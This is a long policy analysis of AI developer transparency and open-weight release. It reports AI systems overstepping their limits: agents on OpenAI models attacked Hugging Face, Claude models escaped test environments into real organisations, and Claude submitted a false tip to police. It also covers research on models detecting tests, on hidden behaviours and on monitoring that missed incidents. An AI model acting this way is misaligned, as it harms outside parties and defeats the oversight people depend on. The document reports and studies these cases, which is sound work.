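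The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons also changed. It had been a model that could "significantly help" the people who might make them, and in the August report it became a model that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote that its models might give such people significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, saying that the models might give significant uplift could have read as an admission that they had crossed the threshold. thezvi thought substitution for experts was a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that one. thezvi now expects labs to rewrite a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and objects that commitments are meant to bind in exactly those cases.

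### How many published claims a reader could check

*From Claim to Check*, a paper by Chaudhury for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury used a six-field reproducibility rubric to judge whether someone could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 13 of the 61 claims (21%) were directly verifiable.

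The most common reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the test procedure, and no access to the context in which the developer ran the test. If a developer says a model "rarely" helps with dangerous requests, readers don't know what rate would prove the claim wrong. If the developer gives a rate but not the number of attempts or the scoring rules, another team can't repeat the test. Even a full description is of limited use if the test questions are private or the developer tested a version of the model that nobody else can use.

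The risk of helping attackers or rivals can justify only some of this, because giving a number instead of "rarely" would seldom help either group. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at the failures the audit found.

The 21% figure is rough. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and it covered only 61 claims. Even if those were a random sample of everything labs publish, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%. An average of five claims per developer is too few to rank companies, and a different rubric could change the total. More importantly, the audit measured whether readers could check a claim from the published material, not whether it was true. Some true claims may be impossible to check from outside the company.

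Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examines a larger sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, taken from 68 model cards (short documents that accompany downloadable models) on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on language models. It rates 38.1% of the claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated, on a three-point scale based on principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For safety claims alone, the figures were 26.3% and 28.1%. The percentages aren't directly comparable with Chaudhury's because the samples and scales differ, but Mahule's result suggests that making a model downloadable doesn't ensure good evidence for its developer's claims about it.

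### Transparency scores since 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that cover how they build a model, how it works and how people use it. The first edition, in 2023, ranked ten companies, and the highest scores were only 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score reached 58 in 2024, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that it fell to 40 in the latest edition.

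Part of the 18-point drop may come from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, tightened several old ones and scored 13 companies, including newcomers such as DeepSeek and xAI. A company that disclosed exactly as much as in 2024 could have received a lower score, so the drop isn't a clean measure of growing secrecy.

Some companies' scores fell much further. Stanford HAI reported that Meta's score went from 60 to 31, even though Meta had made its name in AI by releasing the weights of its Llama models. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used in training, and what happened after people began using their models. Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, rather than on incentives across the industry.

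### How four failures came to light

The filter gap was one of several failures that AI companies disclosed in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models is the best documented of these, and it later became part of California's lawsuit. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

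| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | That team |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but those in charge don't know about the message board | OpenAI staff |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI system it can't identify | The public |
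| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI staff |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full report, including the signs from late May | The public |

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from which to reconstruct what the attacker did, but it couldn't tell from them whose model was responsible. Only OpenAI could supply that fact, and it did so a day after making the connection. In its timeline, OpenAI gives its own alert more credit than California does in its complaint.

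The first disclosure was also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but did not mention that another team had seen warning signs almost two months earlier. In its August account, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

OpenAI did let outsiders examine some of the evidence. It worked with the security company CrowdStrike, and gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the resulting report, covered events from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the researchers to examine events from a narrower period, 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the signs in late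 May and OpenAI's discovery of the attack on 19 July, so the investigation couldn't show how well the company had handled either.

Readers must also take OpenAI's word for how easily it could have prevented the attack. Based on its own tests after the event, the company says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. Anthropic's filter gap was similar, because an existing safeguard did not cover one part of the company's work. A document can describe such a safeguard accurately without telling readers what it fails to cover.

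OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. It found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, and it reported this publicly on 30 July, about three months after the first case in April. thezvi pointed out that Anthropic's risk report relies partly on automated monitoring to catch misbehaving models, although the company had missed these incidents until OpenAI's disclosure led it to check.

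Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, asked which models, period and types of test the review covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. In a follow-up letter published by his office, he listed these among the questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully. Without the answers, an outsider can't tell whether there were more incidents outside the runs that Anthropic reviewed.

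On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted "a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". It did not name the organisation, saying that the organisations involved had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. It said it had notified each government agency involved. Press reports that month, including Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*, identified the form as a false tip about unsolved murders that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent to a Philadelphia police site in July. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

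In this case the police, an outside party, held some of the evidence because they had received the tip. But one false tip among many gives the recipient little reason to suspect an AI company's test. Anthropic had the records that could show where the tip came from. It described the overall impact as minimal, which the public could not easily assess without knowing which organisations were involved.

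### Credit for disclosure, and the cost of waiting

The labs deserve some credit for these disclosures. The filter gap is the strongest case, because outsiders had little chance of discovering it, and Anthropic reported it and corrected its own earlier rating. A lab has more to lose by admitting bad news than by claiming to be safe. thezvi was sceptical of the risk reports at first, but came to value them because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Counting admitted failures would be a poor way to compare labs, since the lab that looks hardest for problems and reports the most could rank worst.

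OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence of candour. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it with outside specialists and law enforcement, so OpenAI had reason to expect that its role would become public. Disclosing that role first let OpenAI explain the events in its own words. But OpenAI also published details that Hugging Face could not have found in its own logs, such as the missed signs in May.

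Even honest disclosure came late for people relying on the labs for a warning. People who used Anthropic's February rating to judge its models had the wrong rating for almost six months. Except where the law sets a deadline, a company decides when to report a failure and in how much detail, and outsiders can't correct for problems they haven't heard about.

Outsiders also can't tell how representative the published failures are. thezvi viewed the August report favourably on the condition that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst of what it knew. Anthropic fully redacted at least one incident. According to a review in which its Mythos 5 model compared the draft with internal records, that incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment, and Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

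## What outsiders can check when model weights are public

A developer controls most of the evidence about a model it keeps private. If it publishes the weights, it gives up much of that control, because anyone with enough computing power can then repeat its tests, run others that it skipped, and publish the results without asking permission or signing a confidentiality agreement.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the main source of the argument that outsiders need more access to a model than customers get. The paper sorts types of access by what they let an auditor see.

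- Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, as a paying customer does.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access covers the whole model. The auditor can read the weights, record the activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes a text), calculate how small changes would alter the output, and fine-tune the model.
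- Outside-the-box access covers the code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access, but often very little from outside the box.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of access into three levels for evaluators a developer invites. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for models with a large gain in ability, or when the decision to launch depends on the result.

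The weakness of queries is partly arithmetic. If S is the set of inputs an evaluator tries, X is the set of all possible inputs, and h(x) is the harmfulness of the model's answer to x, then

$$\max_{x \in S} h(x) \le \max_{x \in X} h(x)$$

A model may therefore be able to do worse, possibly much worse, than its worst answer in a test. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible inputs of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe.

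Access to a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to look for flattery in sample conversations, but one with the weights can also test whether a classifier can tell from the model's activations if the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics.

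Queries still matter because they test the product people use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access for this reason. An auditor who studied only the weights could miss a broken filter in the service built around them.

### Testing without the developer's filters

Companies that sell access to a model usually run filters around it, and the model has also been trained to refuse some requests. A customer who asks how to grow a dangerous virus and gets no answer can't tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model refused, or the model lacks the ability to answer. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests can leave an evaluator with too little data for a statistically sound result. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters, train away the refusals, and ask as many questions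 as the hardware allows.

Government testers can sometimes get a closed model without its safeguards by asking the developer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were due out a few days later, with American closed models that had their system-level safeguards switched off. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the testers could run only some tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for the other models.

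Public weights also help testers whom a developer might never invite. CAISI, a US government body, tested Moonshot's earlier open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, against a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. Moonshot could have refused to serve CAISI, but it couldn't have stopped the agency from running a downloaded copy.

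### Studying what happens inside a model

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used six open-weight models to study whether models can tell the difference. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each layer of the model, they averaged the difference in activations to get a direction:

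$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\right)$$

They then measured how far the activations for new prompts, taken from real conversations and published tests, pointed along v. At each model's best layer, a randomly chosen real conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen test question more than 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written answers showed no sign that it had detected a test.

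The internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention testing. But when the researchers pushed a model's activations towards the evaluator side, its answers scored 0.2 to 1.5 points higher for awareness of being tested, on a scale from 0 to 3. A customer could have counted the mentions of testing but couldn't have found or altered the signal.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested whether the signal merely reflects the format of test questions, which may look different from real conversations. In the 37 open models studied, the signals survived when the researchers rewrote the prompts. Neither study shows that a model which recognises a test will behave better in it, but both give evaluators a reason not to rely on what models write about being tested.

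### Recovering knowledge that seemed to be gone

Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous material, a process called unlearning. Che and colleagues tested whether this removes the knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to a small Llama 3 model from Meta that had correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Then they tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model itself.

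The most successful unlearning method cut the score to 26%, about what guessing would produce. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so an outsider limited to queries would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Across the eight methods, fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 training steps. One method held the score to 36%, but it had badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

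Fine-tuning attacks usually recovered more than the best prompt attacks did, so an evaluator could also use them on a closed model to estimate, with a margin of safety, what a future prompt attack might extract. Some companies sell fine-tuning for these models, but they choose the method and can block training data.

### Keeping a copy that nobody can change

Outsiders who download a model's weights can repeat a test on the same model for as long as they keep the file. A hosted model can change without its customers knowing, so a different result might come from a different model. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have lasting access to a single version, partly so that developers can't select their best runs. Downloaded weights also let outsiders test without a deadline, whereas outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its launch. The European Union's code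 of practice for general-purpose AI asks for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

A fixed copy can also expose changes in services that claim to run the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text from commercial services with text from Meta's published weights for four Llama models. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 services produced measurably different text. A provider might have compressed the model to save money, added a hidden watermark or fine-tuned it, but the test doesn't identify which. It also misses some changes, typically detecting a difference 77% of the time with about ten samples per prompt.

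A closed model has no public copy to compare it with. A customer could compare this month's answers with last month's, but couldn't tell whether either set came from the version described in the system card.

### What a download leaves unverified

Weights contain traces of the training data but no list of it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) looked for text from 200 books in 14 open models. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from its opening words. But most models had not memorised most of the books, and a model can train on a book without memorising it. The method can therefore show that a text was in the training data, but not that a text, such as instructions for making a pathogen, was absent.

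Many open-weight developers withhold the material that would fill this gap. According to the European Open Source AI Index, Moonshot published the final weights of Kimi K2.5 but not its training code or any weights from before the later stages of training. The Allen Institute does publish earlier weights for its more open OLMo models. Using these, Heidari and colleagues found that OLMo could already distinguish tests from real use to some extent after its initial training, and that the signal became clearer after it trained on example answers.

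Public weights also don't show how a company behaves. For example, publishing the weights of every Claude model would not have exposed Anthropic's filter gap. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open doesn't show how the company guards or uses the stronger Muse Wonder. The agents that attacked Hugging Face allegedly ran on experimental models, so public weights for OpenAI's finished models would not have shown how the company supervised those agents.

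The table lists the access needed to check some common claims. It draws on Casper and colleagues' list of the testing techniques each kind of access allows.

| Claim | Queries | Weights | Code and training data | Company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service refuses dangerous requests | Main check | Cover the model's refusals but not the outer filters | Show how the filters work | Show what got through |
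| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Can disprove it | Can disprove it more often, through fine-tuning | Show what the model could have learned | Show unpublished test results |
| Unlearning removed dangerous knowledge | Weak evidence | Main check | Show the method used | Show earlier failures |
| The training data excluded dangerous material | Occasional hints | Better hints | Main check | Show whether the data handed over is complete |
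| The service runs the released model | Needed for comparison | Needed for comparison | Little help | Show what the servers ran |
| Unreleased models are safe from theft | No help | No help | Little help | Main check, with an inspection |
| Staff monitor models used internally | No help | No help | Show the monitoring software | Main check |
| Managers followed the safety framework | No help | No help | No help | Main check |

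Even the best check can fail if company records are incomplete, or if a provider runs the released model for testers and a cheaper one for everyone else. Cryptographic proofs might eventually solve the second problem.

### The July 2026 letter and the open-source comparison

Many technology companies go further and claim that open weights make AI safer overall. They make this case most fully in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter of 24 July that Anthropic declined to sign. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Amodei replied three days after the letter with warnings about misuse.

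The letter's signatories argue that open weights can improve security. Attackers can breach closed models, which can also fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, each company becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, and defenders can use models comparable to those of their attackers. The signatories compare this to open-source software, which in their view showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

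Most of the letter is about costs, competition and customers' control over their own technology, and many signatories sell the chips or cloud services that open models run on. Their commercial interest doesn't refute the argument, and events that month gave it some support. OpenAI didn't notice for days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself.

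Public model weights are harder to check than open-source software. Programmers can read source code, so someone who finds a flaw can often point to the faulty lines, propose a correction and explain why it works. The maintainers then publish a patch. A model's weights are numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them when the model will lie. Researchers have to infer its behaviour from experiments.

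In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) tested how well such experiments work. They trained models to have hidden behaviours and to deny them when asked, then had an AI investigator try to discover the behaviours. One of the investigator's tools altered the model's activations to make it more honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, in two groups of these models, the investigator found 42–44% of the hidden behaviours without this tool, 35–39% with it, and 83–91% with a newer version.

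Both sides can cite these results. White-box access didn't help, or made results worse, until somebody built a better tool, so a flaw in a public model may go unnoticed for a long time. But outsiders could build that tool because they had a model whose activations they could alter, much as the letter predicts. Flaws may be harder to find in an ordinary model than in this test, where the researchers had planted something to find.

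Flaws in public weights are harder to fix than to find. Developers can train a model to behave better, but Che and colleagues' results show how quickly a user can reverse such training. Nobody can recall the old version either, whereas the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). The letter itself concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

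Old copies of open-source software survive too, but users usually want the patch because the flaw endangers them. Someone who wants a model's help with an attack has a reason to keep the unpatched copy. The software comparison therefore works best for flaws that hurt the model's own user, such as biased or unreliable answers, and worst for abilities that the user can turn against others.

Open models do not yet behave better than closed ones on average either. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models for honesty, manipulation and similar traits. Closed models averaged 4.05 on a five-point scale and open ones 3.41, and the bottom nine were all open. The study suggests that the big labs' spending on safety training explains much of the difference. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came seventh, so a developer that makes the effort can publish a well-behaved model, although users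 can still undo that behaviour.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to account for such tampering before it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" danger threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

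In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified their own model as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to find errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

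One biology test shows why examining the model as released wasn't enough. The test consisted of requests for help with the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts scored about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused every question. After the hostile training, it beat the experts, though it still did worse than they did at correcting laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High". On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than an open model from DeepSeek that also had web access. The hacking training made little difference. In simulated networks, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints.

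OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged the release's marginal risk, the risk it added to what people could already do, to be small. They had not given the rival open models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably understated how dangerous those models already were. But they warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases from a series of releases could add up to a high level of danger. Their tests also used small training sets and fairly simple tools, and attackers can keep applying newer methods to the same weights for years.

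OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the experiments. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise for hostile training on that scale. One reviewer, METR (2025), received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from an earlier trial on another model. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. Among other changes, OpenAI fixed a biology test that had overestimated performance and added training data closer to that test.

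The review covered only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had fixed thresholds in advance, but did not reveal them or its reasons for choosing them. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous, but not whether the results justified the rating.

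Anyone with the money and skill can now repeat the hostile training on the same weights. In CAISI's benchmark comparisons, gpt-oss solved 42% of the tasks in one hacking test, compared with 66% for GPT-5. That fits OpenAI's view that the model trailed the best closed ones, although the comparison didn't measure what hostile training could add. If a later experiment shows that OpenAI underestimated the danger, the company can't withdraw the weights people have already downloaded.

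## The case for not releasing powerful models

Advocates of keeping the most capable models closed argue that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Nobody can undo the release, users can strip the safeguards from their copies, and the developer can't see what they do with them. In some fields, attackers may gain more from the model than defenders.

### What a developer gives up

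A developer who regrets a release can ask Hugging Face and similar sites to delete the weights, but anyone who already has them can keep and share them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional", because a company can open a closed model later but can't reverse an open release. Some of them work for Z.ai, which publishes the open GLM models, so closed labs aren't the only ones making this point. This favours waiting when the danger is unclear, because a lab that holds a model back for six months can still release it afterwards.

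Safeguards don't last long after a release either. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. An attacker doesn't need to know how to fine-tune a model, because one skilled person can do the work and share the result. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it on ordinary, harmless data.

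Licences offer little protection against misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes.

A company that sells access to a model can watch for suspicious requests and keep records for investigators. When people run a model on their own computers, the developer can't see their requests and has no logs to search after an attack. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. But an attacker can rent computing power or pay a hosting company to run the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that specialised hosts know which models they are running, so developers could arrange some monitoring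 with them, though this would miss anyone who runs the model privately.

### When attack outruns defence

Everything above applies equally to a harmless model, so the case against release also needs a reason to think wide access will help attackers more than defenders.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors, accepts that publishing ordinary software has mostly helped defenders, but gives several reasons why powerful AI models are different. Attackers can disable a model's safeguards, add new dangerous abilities through further training, and study the weights to find flaws they would not otherwise have found. Defenders need much more time and money to research and fix those flaws.

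They concluded that the models of 2023 probably did not yet pose the most extreme risks, but that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially". Such models might become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved. Until then, labs could provide some of the benefits of openness by releasing models in stages or giving researchers and auditors special access.

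The number of people with access matters because a catastrophe may need only one attacker. Suppose that n people could build a biological weapon with a model's help, and that each has an independent chance q of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is then

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

A technology that almost nobody wants to misuse could still be too dangerous to give to everybody. If each person with access to a model has a one in 100,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 0.1% with 100 people and about 63% with 100,000. These numbers of people are invented, and good defences would stop some attacks.

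In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an organism that was cheap to engineer and very expensive to defend against. He argued that in a world of many independent actors, somebody would eventually release it.

Bostrom worried more about the race between labs. If they all share their algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. The leader may then lose its lead to a less careful rival if it spends six months installing a safety mechanism, or accepts one that makes its system slower. This argument applies mainly to published science and code, although public weights also help rivals catch up.

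Bostrom saw advantages in openness too. It speeds up the spread of useful technology and makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. Labs could try to get the advantages of both openness and secrecy by starting open and closing later, which is roughly what Sutskever had proposed privately at OpenAI. But Bostrom pointed out that if a lab can abandon openness when the technology becomes powerful, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits.

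### Amodei's position in July 2026

Dario Amodei made a narrower version of the argument in Anthropic's published reply to the July 2026 letter on open weights. He denied wanting a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or for severe repression. This danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

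His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open models may carry more of this risk than closed ones, whatever country they come from. But he opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, which was reportedly under discussion in Washington. The ban would apply to legitimate businesses, which are unlikely to include terrorists and criminals, so it would mostly protect American AI companies from competition.

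Amodei wanted three other measures. The first was to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. The second was to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, and he argued that it could bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones. The third was mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thought the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to some cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too.

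Biology was his main example of a field where attackers might have the advantage. He worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Developing a defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. He therefore rejected the letter's view that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, but said testing should settle the question.

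This position is less restrictive than many of Amodei's critics assumed, but a test that applies equally to open and closed models could still affect them very differently. A closed model with a dangerous ability might pass because filters block its use, while an open model with the same ability would have to pass without relying on any filter that users could remove. Amodei didn't specify what should happen to a model that failed. If it couldn't be released, his rule would effectively ban the most dangerous open models.

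Anthropic also has a commercial interest in limits on chips and distillation, which would hold back some of its competitors. The biology argument depends on what models can do, how hard the laboratory work is, and how quickly governments can respond, not on Anthropic's motives.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem.

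Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the decision to restrict access in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

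The early results give the policy some support. By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. But checking, reporting and patching the flaws had become the hard part. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need advanced tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations, and a private company was therefore choosing who could defend themselves first.

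The public soon got a version of the technology. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. When someone asks Fable about certain risky topics, a weaker model answers instead. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) reported that these guardrails barred Fable's use in areas such as cybersecurity. If Anthropic had released the model's weights, it could not have restricted public use while giving defenders fuller access.

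The timing of Fable's release makes it harder to judge how cautious Anthropic was. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that general access to Mythos-level capabilities would need highly robust safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. It then released Fable with safeguards it considered strong, though it acknowledged that someone would probably find a general way around them eventually.

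Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that to comply, the company had to disable them for every customer. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It thought the order was unjustified because the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

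The shutdown worked, whoever was right about the risk, and nobody could have shut down an open model in the same way. But customers who depend on a closed model can lose it without warning, as these did because of a dispute between its maker and a government. Closed access also reduces privacy. Anthropic's own rules required it to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to evade the safeguards.

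Unauthorized users can also get into a model whose access is restricted. On the day Anthropic announced the Mythos programme, a handful of people from a private online forum got into the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model using information from an earlier leak, Fortune (2026) reported. They had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC, relayed Anthropic's statement that it had revoked their access. Anthropic could do so because the group had used the model through its service and had not taken the weights.

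### How much danger one release adds

Releasing a dangerous model adds little risk if criminals can already get the same help from a search engine or another open model. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that the debate should be about marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds compared with existing technology, closed models or some other stated alternative.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing whether open models add to the risk of misuse. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete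 in six. Those six studies hadn't shown that open models made things worse, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

The risk added by open models varied with the type of misuse. Open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from software that automatically finds vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could also use AI.

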